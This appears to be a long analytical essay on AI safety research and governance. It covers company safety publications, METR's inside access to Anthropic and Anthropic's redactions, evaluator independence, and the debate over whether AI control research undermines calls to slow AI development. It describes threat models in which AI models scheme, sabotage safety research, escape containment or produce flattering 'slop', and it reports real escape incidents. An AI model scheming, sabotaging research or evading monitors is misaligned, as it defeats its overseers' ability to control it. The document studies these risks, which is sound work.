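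### What companies study less after release

Strauss and colleagues covered a longer period and defined safety more broadly than Delaney and colleagues. Their sample contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

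These safety papers were about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', on the only reading that makes the published totals add up. So the companies were not neglecting safety as a share of their output. Strauss and colleagues object to the kind of safety research the companies chose. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and moved away from bias, which only the academics were studying by the end.

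Only 4% of company papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that includes persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, hallucinations and copyright. Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to study such harms work for companies that would suffer if they found any. That is a plausible motive for avoiding this research, and lawsuits over several of these harms had already begun.

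But the figure for universities was not much higher, at 6%. University researchers don't lose sales by publishing a paper on chatbots' bad medical advice, so commercial motives can't explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may come from the method, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and would have missed papers that used other words. Their second explanation is that academics can't get the data.

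Companies' choices may influence what other researchers study. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and compared citations across all the generative AI research. The companies' 1,527 papers averaged about 78 citations each, while the universities' 3,578 papers averaged about 22. Some of that difference surely comes from papers that introduced popular models, which researchers cite whether or not they care about the company's other interests.

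The sample ends in March 2025, before most of the companies' published work on monitoring agents. That work studies systems in use, so it goes some way towards what Strauss and colleagues wanted. But developers have mostly studied agents that work inside the company, such as coding agents, which doesn't help a customer who gets bad financial advice from a chatbot.

### Research without inside access

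A university team can do a lot of oversight and control research without a developer's help. It can work on the theory of debate, test commercial models, retrain models that anyone can download, or build a simulated company and see whether an agent can sabotage it. Ren and colleagues needed only this kind of access for their work on safetywashing.

Other projects run into limits sooner. Engels and colleagues, for example, could not train proprietary models to act as attackers, which probably weakened the attackers in their games.

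Outside researchers are most limited when they study how well control works in practice. For example, they could build a database like the billing database that the company's coding agent maintains, and test whether a publicly available agent can get a flaw past a monitor. That test would not show whether the company's own monitor was running on a given day, how many alarms it raised, or whether anybody read them. Shah and Flynn could analyse a million tasks by Google's coding agents because both researchers work for Google.

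Strauss and colleagues list other evidence that only the companies hold, including records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and internal test results. Companies sometimes analyse this evidence and publish a summary, but they choose what to analyse. For example, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy covered people who used its app but not businesses that built products on its models.

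The lack of access also makes it hard to interpret an absence of published evidence. If a literature review finds no developer that uses debate in training, its readers can't tell whether no developer does or whether one does and regards it as a trade secret.

### METR at Anthropic

METR has had more inside access than most outside groups, and it gained that access in stages. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's drafts with and without redactions. At that stage, it was assessing an argument the company had written.

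The next stage was to test the company's systems directly. In March 2026, METR (2026) announced that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems, and its staff answered questions throughout. Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time of the announcement. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

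Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff received a copy, which was redacted. At first, even most of Rein's colleagues could not check the work, though METR published more detailed findings in May. The exercise would not appear in a count of academic papers, although it was one of the few outside tests of control in a real company.

OpenAI has since allowed something similar. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found new weaknesses. METR published its account in October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack.

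That month, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

The first large result was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing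 the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is an index that combines benchmark scores.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
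| The same models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

From the public figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that the pace of progress has barely increased or that it has nearly tripled. METR's own judgement is firmer, partly because METR saw evidence unavailable to the reader.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

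To give readers some protection, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

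One of the missing parts is an analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop AI from speeding up research much further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted it. METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anyone deciding how soon control will have to work on much stronger models needs to know whether METR is right, but outsiders can't check its analysis.

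The public version of Anthropic's August risk report omitted details that METR could read in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) shows in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

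The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side of it was correct. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic could have pointed this out.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced later in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though the review may or may not have influenced that decision.

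A report can also have no redactions and still rely mainly on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. In an earlier review of a report Anthropic wrote in February 2026, METR noted that it had no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not consider whether the company should have published more.

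### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have respectable reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic argues that malicious people could use some of it and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A full description of a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to evade it. A misaligned model might also learn from it, since developers train models on text from the internet.

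The reason Anthropic gave for its redactions is more awkward because it is both a safety argument and a commercial one. If a competitor learned exactly how Anthropic had sped up its research, AI development as a whole might go faster, and the competitor might also catch up with Anthropic. Someone who supports differential progress could agree with every redaction and still be unable to tell whether Anthropic had made it for safety or commercial reasons.

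A developer that shares secrets with an evaluator, such as its training data, also risks having them stolen. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

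METR tries to reduce the risk of leaks by limiting what its own staff know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This also leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake in the analysis.

Legal risk also deters companies from sharing data. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies might face lawsuits over what their data revealed, and California has already used OpenAI's disclosures against it in court. They suggest giving outside researchers standardised access to records of how AI systems behave in use, along with legal protection for companies that provide it. That could work for studying harm to customers, but it would help less with a question like the one METR studied, because a competitor could learn something from almost any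 honest answer.

### What governments can see

Governments can sometimes require access to information and models that independent evaluators can only request. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to provide documents and access to their models. California receives summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from internal use, and these summaries are not automatically public. A government can also compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which a charity like METR would not normally have.

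Much government access still depends on developers' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement rather than under a law that compels them. Governments can also lose access they have by law. Delaney and colleagues cite President Biden's order requiring companies to share the results of certain safety tests with the American government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

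Government access only partly solves the public's problem, because an official who reads a confidential summary can question the company, but citizens still have to trust both the company and the official. Government access would help most where an evaluator has reached a conclusion but cannot publish the reasons. Mowshowitz, for example, wants Congress to obtain METR's full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

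Officials would also need someone to help them understand it, and the field is small. METR works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a regulator might end up relying on METR for a second opinion on METR's own findings.

### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets the financial part of this standard. It says it is funded by donations, though it accepts free use of models from several developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's free tokens. But it could not replace its access to Anthropic's internal data, which only Anthropic can provide.

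Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges wrote this in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

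The complaint about closeness draws on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR itself would probably have to withdraw if its staff who dealt with Anthropic had to be as independent as accountants doing an audit. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

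METR's published work is some evidence that these ties have not stopped it from criticising AI companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully automate research. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access over the following months.

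Outsiders can't know whether METR would have been harsher if it had fewer friends at Anthropic. Its published criticisms show only that it is willing to say some unwelcome things. They also date from a period when Anthropic wanted a reputation for openness, so outsiders can't tell from them what would happen if a review threatened a major release.

I find no good reply to Gyges's point about authority, and METR's reports do not pretend to offer one.

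Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor. METR can publish its opinion, subject to redactions, but it cannot stop a release and must rely on others to act. A law could make access compulsory, but it would not supply the staff, and METR already struggles to hire.

Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to several more, including Hugging Face. With several evaluators, one group's friendships or blind spots are less likely to decide the result. But a company could also choose among them to get a favorable result. Delaney and colleagues warned that developers might prefer evaluators whose tests are easy to pass, as some companies have preferred lenient accountants.

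Suppose, for illustration, that five evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one passes it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A company that can choose which evaluator's result to publish can probably find a favourable one. If every evaluator publishes its own result, the other results will usually reveal a problem that the favourable one misses. An evaluator's right to publish without the company's approval therefore matters at least as much as being able to work in the company's office.

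According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeating METR's assessment would be difficult at present because another team would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and only Anthropic can decide to share it.

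## Does work on control weaken the case for slowing AI development?

Many people who fear advanced AI want developers to slow down, or to stop until researchers know how to make stronger systems safe. Control researchers often share this fear, but they work on how to get through the period safely if developers continue anyway. Critics suspect that this work makes it easier for developers to continue. If a company can point to its safeguards against a misaligned model, politicians and the public have less reason to ask why it is building such a model.

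### The case for control

Redwood Research starts its strategic case for control with what developers could do now. Nobody can yet confirm that a highly capable model is aligned, and Redwood thought it plausible that this would still be true after ten more years of research. Developers could, however, restrict a model's access and check its work, which would take serious effort but no scientific breakthrough.

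Redwood also counts it as a success when a developer catches a model trying to do harm. A company can treat misalignment as a theory until that happens, but Redwood argues that afterwards there is a far higher chance of a shutdown that lasts until somebody has a credible solution. If Redwood is right, control could supply the evidence that campaigners for a slowdown lack.

Redwood expects people to agree more easily on what counts as good evidence of control than on what would show that a model is aligned. A developer could promise to pass a control test, an outside evaluator could run it, and a law or international agreement could eventually require it.

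The most ambitious hope is that controlled AI systems could do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. Redwood gives an example in which a company would need 30 years, at its normal pace, to make all earlier safety work obsolete. With a model that speeds up research 30 times, and three months to set up the safeguards, the total is

30 years / 30 + 3 months = 15 months.

A model that speeds up research 3,000 times would do the same work in under four days, but the safeguards would still take three months. This model would be much more dangerous and save only about a year, so Redwood sees little reason to hurry to build it.

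However, by Redwood's own account, the plan depends on a slowdown more than it competes with one. If developers build as fast as they can, Redwood thinks the first uncontrollable models might arrive only six months or a year after the first models useful enough for this research. That is less than the 15 months in the example. Redwood therefore wants the leading companies to use their head start, which it guessed was one to three years, to delay uncontrollable models. It would use political support partly for control and partly for more delay.

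### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that control deals with only a small part of the danger. His argument runs as follows:

1. Control research is about one kind of failure, scheming, in one kind of system, the first AI that can greatly speed up research.
2. Such a system might scheme successfully, and Wentworth finds estimates of 2% to 20% sensible. But most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
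3. Early systems therefore matter mainly because they might work out how to align superintelligence.
4. They will probably produce work that looks right and isn't, which Wentworth calls "slop". Nobody can safely test a proposed solution on a real superintelligence, so the company's researchers accept it.
5. The company builds superintelligence with the false solution, and people permanently lose control.

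This story doesn't require any model to deceive anyone, so a company could establish that its AI researcher was not scheming and still get a wrong answer from it. Wentworth adds variants in which the AI flatters the safety team by defending the team's favourite ideas, or a large company implements a watered-down version of a good solution. The fourth step resembles Bowkis and colleagues' concern about tasks that people are bad at judging.

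Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied in the comments that this was a reasonable account of control's limits, but not a reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. He thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is robustly good, and that people who would ignore the problem should explain why. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, though he conceded that his colleagues had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

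Another reader put invented numbers on Wentworth's model, in which

chance of survival = (1 − risk from early systems) × (1 − risk from superintelligence).

The reader set the risks at 10% and 99%, and assumed that a billion dollars would roughly halve the odds of disaster at whichever stage it was spent on. Spending it on control cuts the 10% risk to 5%, and spending it on alignment cuts the 99% risk to 98%. The reader concluded that both were worth funding, but the gain from alignment is 18 times as large. The lower rows of this table apply the same assumption to smaller risks and show that the gap depends on how dangerous superintelligence is.

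| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra money | With money for control | With money for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

So the model supports Wentworth's priorities for anyone who shares his pessimism, but gives no reason to prefer alignment if the two risks are equal. It also treats the stages as separate, but if control helps people get sound research from early systems, as Shlegeris hopes, it lowers the later risk as well.

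Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Another exchange under the post is more relevant to a slowdown. A commenter objected that people would use any method of getting research out of AI to build superintelligence at least as much as to align it. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to most alignment plans that don't include a pause, and that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". Someone else suggested that control might still favour safety, because a scheming model would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capabilities research. But such a model might also have reason to sabotage capabilities research, since a superintelligence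 could destroy the model along with everyone else. Nobody in the exchange settled the point.

### MIRI's turn to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment instead. By 2020 its leaders judged that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

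In 2023, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It said in a strategy update that it did so because it did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. It now wants major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. Failing that, it wants governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

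MIRI called its policy work "very unlikely to save us" but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. By then, ChatGPT's release had made officials and the public more willing to listen. At a forum in the US Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI could contribute more through research that would help governments write safety standards, and she did not expect much regulation within one to three years. MIRI has moved partly in her direction. A member of its communications team later said that it had a new Technical Governance Team and still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

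MIRI doubts that alignment can succeed in time, but that doesn't make control harmful. MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for groups including Redwood, and sends job applicants to Redwood. Somebody must also decide when to use an off switch, and a failed control test is one of the few triggers that a government could write into a rule. MIRI's position is a stronger argument against the hope that controlled AI systems will finish the alignment research, since it implies that nobody would know how to check their answers.

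### Warning shots and false confidence

Kulveit (2025) argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that societies already have many ways to resist a takeover and would defeat most of the weak AI systems that control would stop. Without control, the public would see a medium-sized accident and might demand action. Control would prevent that accident but not a later takeover by a system too strong for the safeguards.

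Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the worst flood destroys more than it would have without the dam. Developers could also hide the smaller incidents that control stops. Kulveit expects a company that stops an attack to announce something like "our safety systems performed as designed", with no detail that would alarm anyone.

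A control researcher replied that the most dangerous things a model could do inside a company, such as quietly sabotaging safety research, would never cause a public accident, and that without control nobody would find out about them. The researcher also expected no publicly visible accidents until it was too late to act on them. Another reader thought it wrong to let a disaster happen in the hope that people would learn from it. Kulveit denied advocating deliberate warning shots, and asked whether any developer would really shut down a model it had caught sabotaging its work.

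These arguments predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which has provided some evidence for Kulveit's view of warning shots. The public saw an accident, and it drew a response. California sued, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how developers think about building larger models safely.

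The companies, however, responded with more control as well as more caution. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. They had also announced the escapes themselves, and California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. So developers do not always hide such incidents, though outsiders can't know how many go unreported.

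Kulveit's dam analogy matters more as people come to depend on control. *Announcing ControlConf 2026* said that control techniques were close to being "load-bearing" for the safety of real AI agents.

Safeguards could also give a company political cover to refuse a pause. In August 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A safety case is supposed to support this kind of conclusion, though critics can call it cover. Whether the statement was reasonable depends on whether the safeguards work.

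OpenAI, by contrast, slowed the release of its Astra model that month after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and it introduced new safety practices. Two companies' decisions in one month can't establish a pattern. Showing that control causes false confidence would require evidence that a developer or a government took a risk it would have refused without the safeguards. The claim that control serves as permission to deploy is hard to prove for the same reason.

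### Should safety researchers work at frontier developers?

People often confuse the argument about false confidence with the complaint that safety researchers who work for AI developers give those companies a reputation for safety. That complaint may apply to an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who has never worked on control, but it doesn't apply to a control researcher at a university or a government institute.

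Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that his employer and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters for a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

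The day before the protest, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The statement's contact addresses belong to the charity. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public. They also say that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did drop its main pause commitment, but it published the new policy and its reasons, so "quietly" seems unfair, at least for that change.

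The signatories include Dan Hendrycks, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, who signed as chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also singles out Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading without agreeing that it should slow down. The text they signed doesn't discuss AI control research or ask for a pause. The text is evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of some prominent safety researchers, but not that its safeguards fail.

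Anthropic answers that it wants to make developers compete on safety by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt makes a better argument for working at a developer. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he sorts possible futures by how much support safety gets from companies and governments, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover in each. He puts the risk at 7% when safety gets the most support. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with a limited share of the company's computing power and little backing from management. In Plan E, almost nobody inside the company is trying to reduce the risk, and he puts it at 75%.

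These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much harm resignations could do. If everyone on the small team leaves in protest, the company may move from Plan D to Plan E. Greenblatt concludes that people should focus on improving Plans C and D, where staff and managers at the companies matter most.

That argument is strongest for someone whose work changes what the company does, and weak for someone whose main effect is to reassure customers and recruits. Leaving doesn't reliably slow AI down either. Seven people who left OpenAI, partly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, founded Anthropic, another AI developer.

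### The Axios report

Doubts have spread well beyond the people who resigned. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described debates over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. They said rapid advances had made some models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want training to stop.

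OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

Axios did not name its sources or report what share of employees agree with them. It also uses "control" loosely, so the tests may not have been control evaluations in Redwood's sense. Still, neither company's reply contradicts the account.

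Anthropic is right about internal use. A coding agent used only inside a company may still have access to the company's code and computers, and to the training of its successor. Keeping models internal therefore makes control more important, while giving outsiders fewer chances to notice a failure.

The report also bears on Redwood's request that developers hold off on building any model they could not control. If the employees are right about some of these models, supporters of control should want the companies to hold back, for much the same reasons as supporters of a pause.

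The same models' impressive results are weak evidence against Wentworth's view. He expects AI to make real breakthroughs where work is easy to check and to produce slop where it is hard to check, and he thinks the alignment of superintelligence is hard to check. One of the models helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that is consistent with his view because other people can check a proof.

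### Too few techniques or too little willingness?

The opening talk at *ControlConf 2026* raised the hypothesis that developers lack the willingness to give up capability for safety more than they lack safety techniques. If so, a new technique may change very little.

Suppose a developer will give up at most 5% of its coding agent's useful work for safety. A monitor would reduce that work by 2% and tighter access limits would reduce it by 6%, so the company installs only the monitor. It would not install a new safeguard that reduced the work by 15%, however effective it was. If engineers halved the loss from the access limits, the company would install both safeguards, for a total loss of 5%. It would also install both if a law made it accept a loss of 8%.

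The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that funders should give up on technical work. It favours making existing safeguards cheaper over inventing expensive ones. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI similarly called for safety techniques so effective that adopting them gives a company an advantage over its competitors. A monitor that saves people from approving every command may provide such an advantage, but it is harder to imagine a safeguard that mostly forbids things doing so. Redwood guessed that once AI had doubled the speed of a company's research, controlling its models would take about 10% of the company's resources.

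Competition seems to be a large part of the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again. Some developers say they would accept limits that bound everyone. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has called for binding regulation and no longer thinks transparency is enough. A company that means this would be more willing to limit its development under a law that also bound its competitors, and passing such a law is work for people in governance.

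But techniques are also scarce, at least for the newest models. The sources in the Axios report said researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced ones. Someone quoted in a Fortune (2026) article on Coxon's resignation said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The hypothesis is more convincing for the coding agents that companies already sell, because monitors and access limits exist for them and mainly cost money. If no known safeguard can control a model, the remaining options are not to train it or not to run it, and both depend entirely on willingness.

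A funder who accepted the hypothesis would probably put additional money into governance, or into technical work that gives outsiders more influence. At ControlConf, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argued that such influence is unusually valuable. Tanya Verma, co-founder of the company Tinfoil, described secure hardware that would let outsiders audit a developer's AI systems without seeing the work itself. Control tests that an outside evaluator can run would also give outsiders more influence, because a regulator can't enforce a requirement that nobody knows how to check.

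The argument for moving people out of control is weaker. In McAleese's count for 2025, almost as many people already did non-technical work as technical work. Even if the figure for control were several times higher, it would be well below the 20% that Shlegeris was defending. If 50 people worked on control and ten of them moved to governance, control would lose a fifth of its researchers and governance, a field of about 500 people, would grow by 2%. Most of the ten would then have to learn how governments work.

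They might not have long to learn. Several speakers at ControlConf planned around a forecast of about a one-in-four chance of superintelligence by mid-2029.
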